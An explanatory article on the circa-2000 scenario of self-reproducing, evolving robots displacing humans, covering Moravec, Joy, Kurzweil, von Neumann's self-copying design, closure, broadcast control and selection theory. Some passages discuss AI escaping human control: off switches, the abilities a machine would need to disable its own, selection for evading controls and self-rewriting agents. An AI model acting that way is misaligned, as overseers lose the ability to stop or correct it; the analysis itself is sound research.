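# Robots that reproduce, evolve and compete with humans for resources: the scenario of around 2000 and its assumptions

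## The scenario and the assumptions it rests on

Around the year 2000, a few well-known technologists in the United States argued that intelligent robots might build improved copies of themselves, multiply without human help, and take over the matter, energy and space that people depend on. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied most of the reasoning, chiefly in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought it to a far larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April 2000 issue of Wired. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took part in the same debate but expected a rather different outcome. The scenario combines an economic argument about prices with a biological one about evolution, and the two are easily confused.

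### Butler's letter of 1863

The biological half of the scenario is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". Half joking, he treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever, and said that people were building their own successors as masters of the earth.

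Butler also thought that usefulness to people determines which kinds of machines persist, as natural selection does for plants and animals. People keep and copy the machines that serve them well, much as a breeder keeps the best dogs. We can call this breeder selection.

Butler foresaw a comfortable servitude for humans. They would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Until machines had reproductive organs, they would remain "entirely dependent upon man" for the survival of their kind. Butler saw that this dependence might end, because machines already helped to make other machines and people had every interest in taking that further. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

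Humans and machines need each other in Butler's picture, so they do not compete for resources. Moravec's scenario starts when the machines stop needing people.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec had been working towards this scenario for two decades. His essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) already called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", cheaper to produce and maintain than people and therefore likely to win wherever the two compete. It also described self-reproducing robot factories in the asteroids. Solar-powered machines would dig up raw materials, automatic plants would turn these into metals, semiconductors and plastics, and robots would use those to build more robots and plants. Moravec noted that the robot population would grow only if the machines reproduced faster than they wore out. If every ten robots build three new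 ones in a year while one breaks down, the population grows by a fifth each year and doubles in a little under four years.

The scenario required robots more intelligent than any that existed, and Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) set out a timetable for them. It predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart, with the mental power of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and, between 2030 and 2040, a human. Robots of the fourth generation would accept orders as broad as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot", and would design their own successors. According to the mathematician James Case's review *Progress in Robotics* (2000), *Robot* likewise predicted that, after a pause, robots would evolve under their own power, with each generation designing and manufacturing the next. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), a popular article for Scientific American, Moravec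 expected that the first robot with human intellectual abilities would appear in 2040 and that robots would overtake people well before 2050.

Joy reprinted the passage on competition from Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec argued that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors, as when placental mammals from North America displaced the marsupials of South America, and that in a completely free market robots would do the same to people. Robot industries would compete hard among themselves for matter, energy and space, driving the price of all three "beyond human reach". Unable to afford the necessities of life, people would disappear. But he added that real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, and that taxes on the output of robots could support human populations "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

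In this argument, the robot firms compete with one another and harm people as a by-product, without attacking them. Moravec marked this with the word "incidentally". The price mechanism doesn't depend on evolution, because firms that bid ever more for land and energy would push up prices even if people had designed every robot and no robot had ever built another. Reproduction adds growth, since a robot population that multiplies can keep raising its demand.

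In his 1993 essay, Moravec worked out the tax remedy in some detail. Governments would collect corporate taxes from automated industries and pay them out as pensions, lowering the retirement age step by step "towards birth" until almost everyone lived on the proceeds. Robots would have no vote. Lawmakers would write an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into the motives of the robot companies, oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws, and break up any company that grew too large. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the writer Dike Blair asked whether anyone could control the greed of such industries. Moravec answered that it would take some human collusion, with international rules to protect countries unable to protect themselves.

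Most of the real evolution in the scenario happens in space, from about 2100. Companies would move their research into the solar system to escape high taxes and to work on a larger scale. Some parent firms would fail and leave their space divisions without owners or customers. In an account of his views reproduced by Elon University, Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which would turn local materials into machines and use all the available sunlight to run them. Open warfare would be rare, since "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Humans who chose to convert themselves into robots would have to leave Earth and join this population. In the 1993 essay, an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and its materials and energy are then used for another entity's goals.

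Moravec did not expect Earth to stay sheltered from all this indefinitely, writing in *Robot* that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" (p. 154, quoted in Jim Fehlinger's 2001 mailing-list post *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*). His synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, draws the same contrast between "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a time, and "wild" ones, to which the future belongs. He concedes there that robots could displace humans from existence "rather quickly". This did not much alarm him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and thought parents ought to bow out when they can no longer contribute.

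### Joy's "small step" and Kurzweil's merger

Joy said his alarm began in 1998 in a hotel bar, when Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most describes two possible outcomes if machines could do everything better than people. People might let the machines make all the decisions and gradually become so dependent on them that switching them off "would amount to suicide", or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need everyone else. The reader learns only on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

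Kaczynski wrote the dystopian passage in Kurzweil's book, and its subject is human dependence on machines. No machine in it reproduces, evolves or competes with people. Joy came across Moravec's *Robot* at around the same time and found it "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski's argument, though the two are more alike in mood than in reasoning. In Kaczynski's first case, people live on at the mercy of machines they cannot do without, whereas in Moravec's free market they cannot afford the necessities of life.

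Joy himself contributed a date for intelligent robots and the step from them to robots that reproduce. Until 1999 he had expected the growth of computing power to run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. Machines would then be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which made an intelligent robot seem possible by that date. Once such a robot exists, Joy wrote, it is "only a small step" to a robot species, meaning an intelligent robot that can make evolved copies of itself.

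Joy offered little to show that the step is small. A machine that thinks as well as an engineer may still have no mine, chip factory or power station, and it would need the products of all three to copy itself. Later in the article, Joy warned that the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" could arrive suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. This is the closest he came to an argument, but it is a reason not to count on advance warning and doesn't establish the size of the step.

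Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, in which case the machines could not crowd them out. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* opens with the prediction that humans will cease to be the most capable beings on the planet within a century, but adds that whether this is true "depends on how we define human". By 2099, according to Kurzweil's summary of the book's twelfth chapter, there is no longer any clear distinction between humans and computers. People who exist as software far outnumber those who still think with nerve cells, and most of the latter have implants. Humans without implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with those who have them. Kurzweil's article *The Web Within Us* (1999) names such implants as one of the routes to the merger, beginning with devices for patients with Parkinson's disease.

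In his reply *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil did agree with Joy that self-replicating technologies were feasible and dangerous, and said he had helped bring the danger to Joy's attention. They disagreed about the remedy. Joy wanted "relinquishment", giving up certain lines of research altogether, and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. Kurzweil answered that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow prohibitions, for example on machines that carry the full instructions for copying themselves. Under a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", a machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server each time it made a copy.

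Moravec was the most fatalistic of the three. In a talk answering Joy in the discussion *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he said the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at the expense of another. The 1978 essay had applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if the United States halted technological development, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners.

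### What natural selection would mean for machines

Joy's phrase "evolved copies" invokes natural selection, in which inherited variants that leave more copies become more common in a population. This happens, whether or not anyone intends it, when individuals copy themselves, the copies differ a little and pass on their differences, and some of those differences affect how many further copies an individual leaves. Joy mentioned a familiar case, the bacteria that resist antibiotics. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, the few that happen to resist it survive and divide, and after a while most of the population is resistant.

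A small difference in reproduction is enough for one kind of robot to largely replace another, even if no robot attacks another or wants anything. Suppose that robots at a mining site build more robots, and that one of two variants wastes less metal and so leaves 5 per cent more working copies per generation. If the two start out equal in number, the less wasteful variant outnumbers the other by about 131 to 1 after a hundred generations, since 1.05 to the power of 100 is roughly 131. If the site has room for only 1,000 robots, seven or eight of the other variant remain.

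A great deal depends on whether people or the environment determine which machines multiply. In Butler's breeder selection, people choose the machines that please them. In what may be called ecosystem selection, machines reproduce without human control, and which of them persist depends on their surroundings. People also call such machines feral. Moravec's future contains both kinds of selection. On Earth, only the companies whose services appeal to human customers earn enough to survive. Beyond Earth there are no customers, and a machine persists if it can obtain sunlight and rock and withstand competition from its neighbours.

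An animal species cannot suddenly adopt an iron skeleton, but a machine that designs its own successors could make changes of that kind on purpose, as engineers did when they replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors. Moravec expected this but still held that Darwinian selection "will remain the final arbiter", because even a very intelligent designer cannot foresee the future clearly. Some designs will fail, and their makers will perish with them. He imagined each machine keeping a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles beneath its changing design. Constitutions that worked well would slowly spread and bad ones would die out, until the successful ones served as both the DNA and the moral code of the machine world.

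### Grey goo and the single superintelligence

Joy's article also made famous a different danger, which readers have confused with the robot species ever since. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler had described machines of molecular size that build copies of themselves from whatever is around them. In a passage Joy quoted, Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" of this type could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust "in a matter of days". Specialists called this the "gray goo problem".

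Grey goo does not require intelligence, evolution, a market or robots that design better robots. The first successful design would be enough to cause the catastrophe, even if every later copy were identical to it. Joy grouped it with robotics and genetic engineering because all three share self-replication, so one "bot" can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The grouping is fair as a reason for caution about anything that copies itself. But a proof that grey goo is impossible would not refute Moravec's argument, and evidence about intelligent robots has little bearing on grey goo.

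The other extreme is a single superintelligent system that improves itself and never reproduces. Such a system might be extremely dangerous, depending on its goals and power, but it would not undergo natural selection, because there would be no population in which one inherited variant could leave more copies than another. Moravec's space-dwelling machines are close to this case, since he expected them to "propagate less by reproduction than reconstruction", rebuilding themselves repeatedly instead of having offspring. They would still undergo natural selection, because there are many of them, some perish, and the survivors give rise to later generations.

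### Six assumptions

If we set aside grey goo and the lone superintelligence, the full scenario, in which a robot species evolves and displaces people, depends on six assumptions. The price argument alone could rest on just the last two, plus a large and growing stock of robots.

1. Machines can design and program their successors. Moravec expected factory supercomputers by 2025 to take the design of a robot and work out, unaided, the sequence of actions by which other robots could assemble it. Inventing a better design is a further demand, which he left to the human-level machines of the 2030s.

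2. Machines can reproduce without people. Assembly from ready-made parts is not enough for this. The machines, between them, must also obtain the materials, the energy and the components, and the copy must be able to make copies in its turn.

3. Machines undergo natural selection. Their differences must pass from one generation to the next and affect how many copies each machine leaves. For the robots to go feral, people must also have lost control over which machines multiply.

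4. Selection favours taking resources. Moravec himself supplied a reason for doubt. Among long-lived machines with perfect memories, he argued, a reputation for decency pays, because trustworthy machines find partners for exchange far more easily than cheats do. Selection might therefore reward restraint in some settings and grabbing in others.

5. Machines need what humans need, and humans lose the contest for it. Both need energy, materials and room. But robots do not eat or breathe, and Moravec expected their factories to move to cheap sites that people dislike, too hot, too dry or too far underground, and eventually off the planet, where sunlight is plentiful and nobody lives. The more the two sets of needs diverge, the weaker the comparison with rival species becomes.

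6. People neither stop the process nor share out the proceeds. These are separate failures, and the authors of 2000 disagreed about both. Joy thought that people could still stop, and Moravec thought that they could not. Yet it was Moravec who believed that voters could tax the robots and live well on the money, for a few generations at least.

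## How a machine could build a copy of itself in theory

Whether machines can reproduce without people is partly a question of logic. The mathematician John von Neumann answered that part in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, half a century before Joy's article. He died before he could prepare the lectures for print. The philosopher Arthur Burks reconstructed them from a faulty transcript and listeners' notes, and published them in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

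Von Neumann started from two observations that seem to conflict. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only build things simpler than themselves and that a line of machines would degenerate within a few generations. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and have become far more complicated over geological time. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, record another common objection, that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

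### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of spare parts. If the parts are too large, there is nothing left to explain, as in Freitas and Gilbreath's example of a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. If the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry. Von Neumann wanted roughly a dozen kinds of part with simple functions, and Burks reconstructed eight of them from notes on lectures of 1948. Four handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a tool that welds, a tool that cuts, and a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal. Von Neumann left the supply of energy for later.

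The machine also carries a description, which he pictured as a chain of girders. A side piece on a link stands for a one and a bare link for a zero, so the chain works like a punched tape and can hold the building instructions for any machine X. Three units make use of it:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of X and builds X out of the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any chain and duplicates it, whatever the chain describes.
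- The controller, C, starts A and B at the right moments, joins things together and cuts them loose.

No single unit can reproduce. But X can be any machine, including the combination A + B + C, and in that case the process runs as follows:

1. C starts B, which duplicates the description of A + B + C.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy of the description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it.

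The offspring now has everything the parent had at the start and can reproduce in the same way. In the lectures, B makes only two copies of the description, which leaves the parent without one. Burks pointed out that if B makes three, the parent keeps one and is as complete as its offspring.

A carries out the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a book-length survey of designs, that this double use removes the paradox. If the machine only carried out the description, the offspring would have a complete body but no description, so it could not reproduce. Copying alone would produce more chains but no machine. The chain can describe A, B and C without describing itself because B copies it for the offspring. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it and translating it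 into proteins, although von Neumann was lecturing more than three years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

A stored description makes it easier for a machine to copy itself but is not logically necessary, because the machine could instead examine its own body and copy what it finds. Von Neumann thought this possible but awkward. A description stored as a chain is easy to copy because it runs in one line, whereas the parts of a machine connect in all directions, and it is hard to keep track of which ones have already been dealt with. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the computer scientist Richard Laing later worked out several logical designs for machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves, starting with almost no information about their own structure.

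### Inherited changes and the complexity threshold

A machine of this type can also build other things. If the chain describes A + B + C + D, the offspring includes D, which may be any device, such as a drill. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, uses the name "maker-replicator" for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory, and traces the concept to von Neumann.

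He also asked what happens when one element changes at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to complete a copy. For example, the controller might start the constructor at the wrong time or fail to release the offspring. A change in the description leaves the parent working but alters the offspring. If the altered passage describes A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. If it describes D, the offspring has a modified device, D′, and can still reproduce. It also receives a copy of the altered description, so its descendants will have D′ too.

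If an error in the chain changes the drill's length from 10 centimetres to 12, every descendant will have a 12-centimetre drill. But if the parent bends its drill at work, the offspring still gets a straight one, because the constructor follows the chain rather than copying the parent's body. Von Neumann proposed including inheritable change in the definition of self-reproduction, since otherwise a growing crystal would qualify. Natural selection also requires inheritable change, among other things.

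Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves. Above it, they can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". In his design, if someone gives the plain machine A + B + C a chain that describes A + B + C + D, its offspring will have a device that the parent lacked. The information about D must come from a designer or a lucky error. Von Neumann did not show that a line of machines would improve without help, and Freitas and Gilbreath say he left the question largely untouched.

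He put the threshold somewhere in the millions of parts, for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no definition of complication, so he used the number of parts as a crude measure. The threshold is therefore a conjecture, although his design makes a good case that some machines would lie above it. Building a machine with millions of parts was no obstacle by the time of Joy's article, when an ordinary desktop processor had tens of millions of transistors. But the threshold concerns parts organised for construction, and those transistors cannot build anything.

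Later work reduced what a machine needs just to copy itself. Von Neumann had replaced his floating parts with an endless checkerboard, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. A machine is a pattern of squares, so claims about it can be proved rigorously. He left the design unfinished, and Burks showed how to complete it. The design contains a universal constructor, which can build any pattern of a very broad class from a description. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, mentions two later simplifications, one of which reduced the number of states but made the constructor more complex. In 1984 Christopher Langton found that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary. His machine, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is a loop of 86 squares on a board where each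 square has eight possible states. Instructions circulate around the loop, and an arm at one corner builds another loop.

Langton's loop has 86 cells, far below the millions, and taken literally it contradicts the idea that small machines can only make simpler ones. But it can only make more loops, and the rules of the checkerboard already do much of what a physical machine would need motors and welding tools to do. A robot species that designs better successors would need the broad constructive ability that von Neumann had in mind, and Langton's result does not make that ability any easier to achieve.

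### Closure

Von Neumann said that by assuming ready-made parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. Without a supply of such parts, machines would have to dig up ore, refine it, and make motors, bearings and chips before any robot could assemble another. Closure is the share of their parts, materials, energy and information that a group of machines can supply without outside help. Machines with full closure would still take in ore and sunlight, but would collect them without people.

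Freitas and Gilbreath suggest testing a factory for closure of parts by imagining it broken down into its components and asking whether the original factory could have made every one. Usually it could not, and making the missing items requires more machines, which have their own components. If a first design contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines needed to make each kind add an average of 0.8 new kinds, the successive additions are 800, 640, 512 and so on. The total approaches 1,000/(1 − 0.8), or 5,000 kinds. If each kind adds one or more new kinds on average, the list never ends and closure is impossible. Even when the list is finite, the machines must also make enough of every part, and make it fast enough.

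We know that the list can end because the world's industry, with people working in it, makes all its own machines. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Joy's "small step" might be small if a single factory is enough, but not if it takes something like a national economy.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design such a factory before 2000 came from a summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the proceedings. One team at the study proposed to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. Five robots would melt the lunar soil into a basalt floor with focused sunlight, and others would strip-mine the surroundings. Chemical plants would separate the soil into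 elements, a fabrication sector would cast parts and cut them with lasers, and assembly robots would turn the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across and could produce 100 tons of its own components per year, enough to copy itself.

If every factory builds one copy a year, there are 512 of them after ten working years, including the setup year. The team assumed the one-year copying time and the seed mass of 100 tons rather than deriving them from the design work. It chose 100 tons as a trial value between earlier estimates, partly because NASA's former administrator had used the figure in public. Its component estimates then added up to between 63 and 146 tons, with a power demand between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The team called these numbers crude and described the design as a proof of principle.

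Its more informative calculations estimate how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. A factory built from only 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms for complete closure, or 4,500 tons of soil per copy. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, or almost 300,000 tons per copy, because some of those elements are extremely rare on the Moon. All the designs, however, reached 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. Going from 90 per cent to complete closure multiplies the soil required by a factor of ten to a thousand. The team therefore advised that it might well be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

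Space engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". Freitas and Gilbreath give as examples microelectronic components, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. (The share of inputs that comes from outside is called the Tukey ratio and equals one minus the closure.) The main difficulty with chips is manufacturing them, rather than obtaining rare elements. Silicon makes up a fifth of the soil of the lunar plains, but the factory lacks the equipment to turn it into a processor. The last few per cent of a robot's mass may well take more machinery to produce than all the rest, so measuring closure by mass hides this problem. A chip weighs a few grams, but the plant that makes it is among the most complex in industry.

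The proceedings also list milestones that are useful for judging any claim that a robot has reproduced. The easiest is a system that duplicates itself from finished parts and subassemblies. Harder milestones require a system to duplicate itself from feedstock such as bars and plates, then from raw materials alone. Eventually, a seed must unpack itself on the Moon and develop into a complete factory. Von Neumann's floating machine is logically complete, but it is at the easiest level.

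### How imports limit growth

A small import can decide how fast a robot population grows. Let each robot have mass m and closure c by mass, so that it contains (1 − c)m of parts that the robots cannot make. If they can import at most S kilograms of such parts a year, the number of new robots per year is at most

S / ((1 − c)m).

A 100-kilogram robot with 95 per cent closure needs 5 kilograms of imported parts. A supply of 5,000 kilograms a year therefore allows at most 1,000 new robots a year, however many robots are available to build them.

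The import limit makes no difference at first. If the population starts with one robot and every robot builds one copy a year, they build 512 robots in the tenth year. In the eleventh they would build 1,024, which is more than the imports allow, so the population then grows by 1,000 a year. After twenty years there are about 11,000 robots, whereas unchecked doubling would have produced more than a million. If each robot lasts ten years before wearing out, the population eventually levels off at 10,000, and any imported spare parts reduce that number further.

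Higher closure raises the limit on annual production but does not remove it. At 99 per cent closure, the same imports are enough for 5,000 robots a year, and at 99.9 per cent, for 50,000. Exponential growth could continue only if closure were complete or imports grew along with the population.

On Earth, imports could quite plausibly grow with the robot population, which weakens the objection from incomplete closure. Robot companies in Moravec's free market could pay for chips out of their sales, and chip makers would have good reason to expand. The chip industry's output, rather than a fixed tonnage of imports, would then limit growth. But as long as people make the missing parts, they can refuse to deliver them, so the machines would still have the dependence on humans that Butler noticed in 1863.

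Freitas and Gilbreath discuss how a manufacturer could exploit this by selling a "mule", a factory without some element that it needs to reproduce. They did not expect the restriction to last long, because it would invite a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restore the missing ability. They also described the danger that Joy later publicised: a compact, freely reproducing system on Earth could compete with humans for living space and energy, or smother them in its waste.

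### Copying only on instructions from outside

People can withhold information as well as parts from a self-copying machine. Von Neumann's machine, like every living organism, carries the complete plan for its own construction. In the broadcast architecture, which Kurzweil recommended in his reply to Joy, a central computer keeps the plan and sends instructions one by one to many simple constructors. The NASA team had already considered a lunar factory that would reproduce its own hardware but get its information from workers on Earth, who would control it remotely.

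Merkle developed the idea for assemblers, hypothetical machines of molecular size that build things almost atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle recount that his first sketch, in 1992, had a computer on board and a sensor that picked up instructions as pressure waves in the surrounding liquid. By the end of the year he had moved the computer outside the assembler. He called the remaining constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to follow a command to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Drexler proposed broadcast instructions in the same year. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, in which up to ten million ribosomes build proteins according to messages copied from the DNA.

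In von Neumann's terms, the chain, the copier and most of the controller are now outside the machine, which contains little more than the constructor. Freitas and Merkle list three advantages. The part that has to reproduce is smaller and simpler, operators can quickly set it to build something new, and it is "inherently safe" because it can do nothing on its own. A constructor that drifts out of range of the transmitter stops. Keeping the plan outside the machine would also prevent most inherited change. If a constructor is damaged, the next one is still built from the central plan, so the damage passes on only if the faulty machine builds the same fault into its offspring.

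Freitas and Merkle combine this with dependence on materials not available in nature. Their own assembler design would run on simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that it would not compete with living things for carbon. Both also helped to draft the guidelines of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in 1999 and 2000. For machines that carry their own plans, they quote a rule that the plan should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A change to D, which the copies of von Neumann's machine could otherwise inherit, would then be as fatal as a change to A, B or C.

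These measures protect well against grey goo but much less against the scenario of Moravec and Joy. A transmitter does not limit how many copies its owner orders, and Moravec's argument about prices applies equally to obedient robots. If the central computer is itself an intelligent machine, it and its constructors become a self-reproducing system once they can build another such computer. Merkle's constructors are safe because they have almost no memory or intelligence, whereas Moravec's robots can design their own successors, so they could also record the instructions they receive or write new ones.

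The NASA team had worried about such intelligent machines. It suggested simple ways to stop factories, such as a counter in the instructions that ends reproduction after a set number of generations, or a radio signal from Earth that cuts the main power. For swarms of smaller machines, it even considered mechanical predators. But it doubted that any built-in rule would restrain a machine able to reprogram and rewire itself. Freitas and Gilbreath list four abilities that a machine would need, at a minimum, to find and disable its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs, and altering its own hardware or connections. The team could not say whether these four would be enough.

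A safe design also does not prevent someone from choosing a different one. Freitas and Merkle wanted laws against unsafe replicators but conceded that criminals or rogue states might build them anyway. Against those replicators, they relied on defences like those used against harmful organisms, which they expected to work at least as well against machines. This expectation was untested because nobody had built such machines.

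## When copying becomes natural selection

In von Neumann's design, a machine passes an altered drill to all its descendants, but the new drill will spread only if the machines that carry it leave more copies than machines without it. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and the offspring of prolific individuals tend to be prolific too. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

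The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the third condition a little too strict, because it is enough for the trait itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on.

These conditions don't mention genes, and Lewontin noted that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture. A program file that one robot copies into another would therefore qualify. Very simple things can meet the conditions. Lewontin cited experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a solution containing only building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a substance that slows copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those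 rates, after an hour one mutant molecule would have about 40,000 times as many descendants as one original molecule.

Natural selection doesn't require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though neither takes anything from the other. Robots that copied themselves faster would likewise become a larger share of the robot population while ore and sunlight were still plentiful, so natural selection could be well under way before robots competed with people for anything.

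Speed can matter even when every individual leaves the same number of offspring. Suppose robots of two designs each build two copies and then wear out, but one design takes a day to do this and the other takes two. Starting from one robot of each design, there are 1,024 of the faster design after ten days and only 32 of the slower. Godfrey-Smith uses a case like this to show that definitions of natural selection based only on the number of offspring are incomplete.

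### What varies, what is inherited and who decides

Natural selection would have almost no effect on a production line of identical robots. Variation could come from rival manufacturers, different software versions, copying errors or deliberate redesign. Each new robot would inherit whatever goes into its plan or program, which might include things an earlier robot learned, if that robot copies its memory too.

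It is harder to say who decides which robots are copied. If their owners decide, the robots are under breeder selection, and Lewontin's conditions can still hold. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and he is right when it comes to defining evolution. But the distinction matters a great deal for the scenario of 2000, because owners who choose which robots to copy can also select against traits they dislike. Evidence that robots or programs evolve therefore does not by itself show that they have escaped human control.

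Biologists and AI researchers have recently asked the same questions about software. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry coined the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a published comment on their paper, proposes that regulators check five things about an AI system: whether it can start new copies of itself; whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in a form that copies inherit; whether these are altered, for example by further training or the system's own rewriting; whether certain variants are favoured, for example by benchmark scores, sales or success at evading controls; and whether the system has access to the outside world through web browsers, rented computers or robots.

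The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, with reproduction made explicit. Rana and Singh sum them up in the question "Can this system become a lineage?" One of their examples is Continual Harness, a method by which an AI agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during a single run. This provides variation and a way to store it. But natural selection needs a population, so it would begin only if several such agents passed on their rewritten instructions to differing numbers of copies. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry themselves describe the self-copying of present AI systems as "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to selection that nobody controls.

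### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether a population will evolve but not how fast. For that, biologists often use an equation that George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

- z is the trait of interest, measured in each parent. For a trait that a robot either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0.
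- z̄ is the average of z, which for such a trait is the share of robots that have it, and Δz̄ is the change in this average from one generation to the next.
- w is relative fitness, a robot's number of copies divided by the average number for the population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, that is, the average of w times z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if robots with the trait tend to leave more copies.
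- Δz, inside the last term, is the difference between a parent and its own offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

The covariance measures selection. The last term measures transmission, which covers everything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

Suppose that half the robots at a site hoard energy, and that this lets them build 1.1 copies each, while the rest build 1.0. Each generation replaces the one before. The average is 1.05 copies, so w is 1.1/1.05, or 1.048, for a hoarder and 0.952 for any other robot. The average of w times z is 0.5 × 1.048, or 0.524. Subtracting the average of w, which is always 1, times the average of z, which is 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.024. If all copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero, and the hoarders' share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation.

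Selection is much slower when almost all robots are alike. With hoarders at 1 per cent of the population, the same advantage raises their share only to 1.1 per cent in a generation. Gardner explains this by writing the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that relates fitness to the trait. The slope is almost the same as before, but the variance has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.01.

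The equation is true by definition, so some biologists have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else, but agrees that it does not contain enough information to follow a population through many generations. That requires an assumption about how fitness behaves, and the simplest is that hoarders always make 10 per cent more copies than others. The ratio of hoarders to others then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. For hoarders to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio must grow by a factor of 9,801, which takes about 96 generations. That is roughly a century if a generation lasts a year and about three months if it lasts a day.

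Selection works far more quickly when the advantage is larger. Lewontin gives the example of the plant *Oenothera*, in which one type of pollen fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as another. If nothing opposed this, the inferior type would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. But the calculation assumes a constant advantage, and advantages seldom stay constant. Once nearly all robots hoard, there may be little loose energy left to hoard, so hoarding would take longer to spread to the last robots or never reach them.

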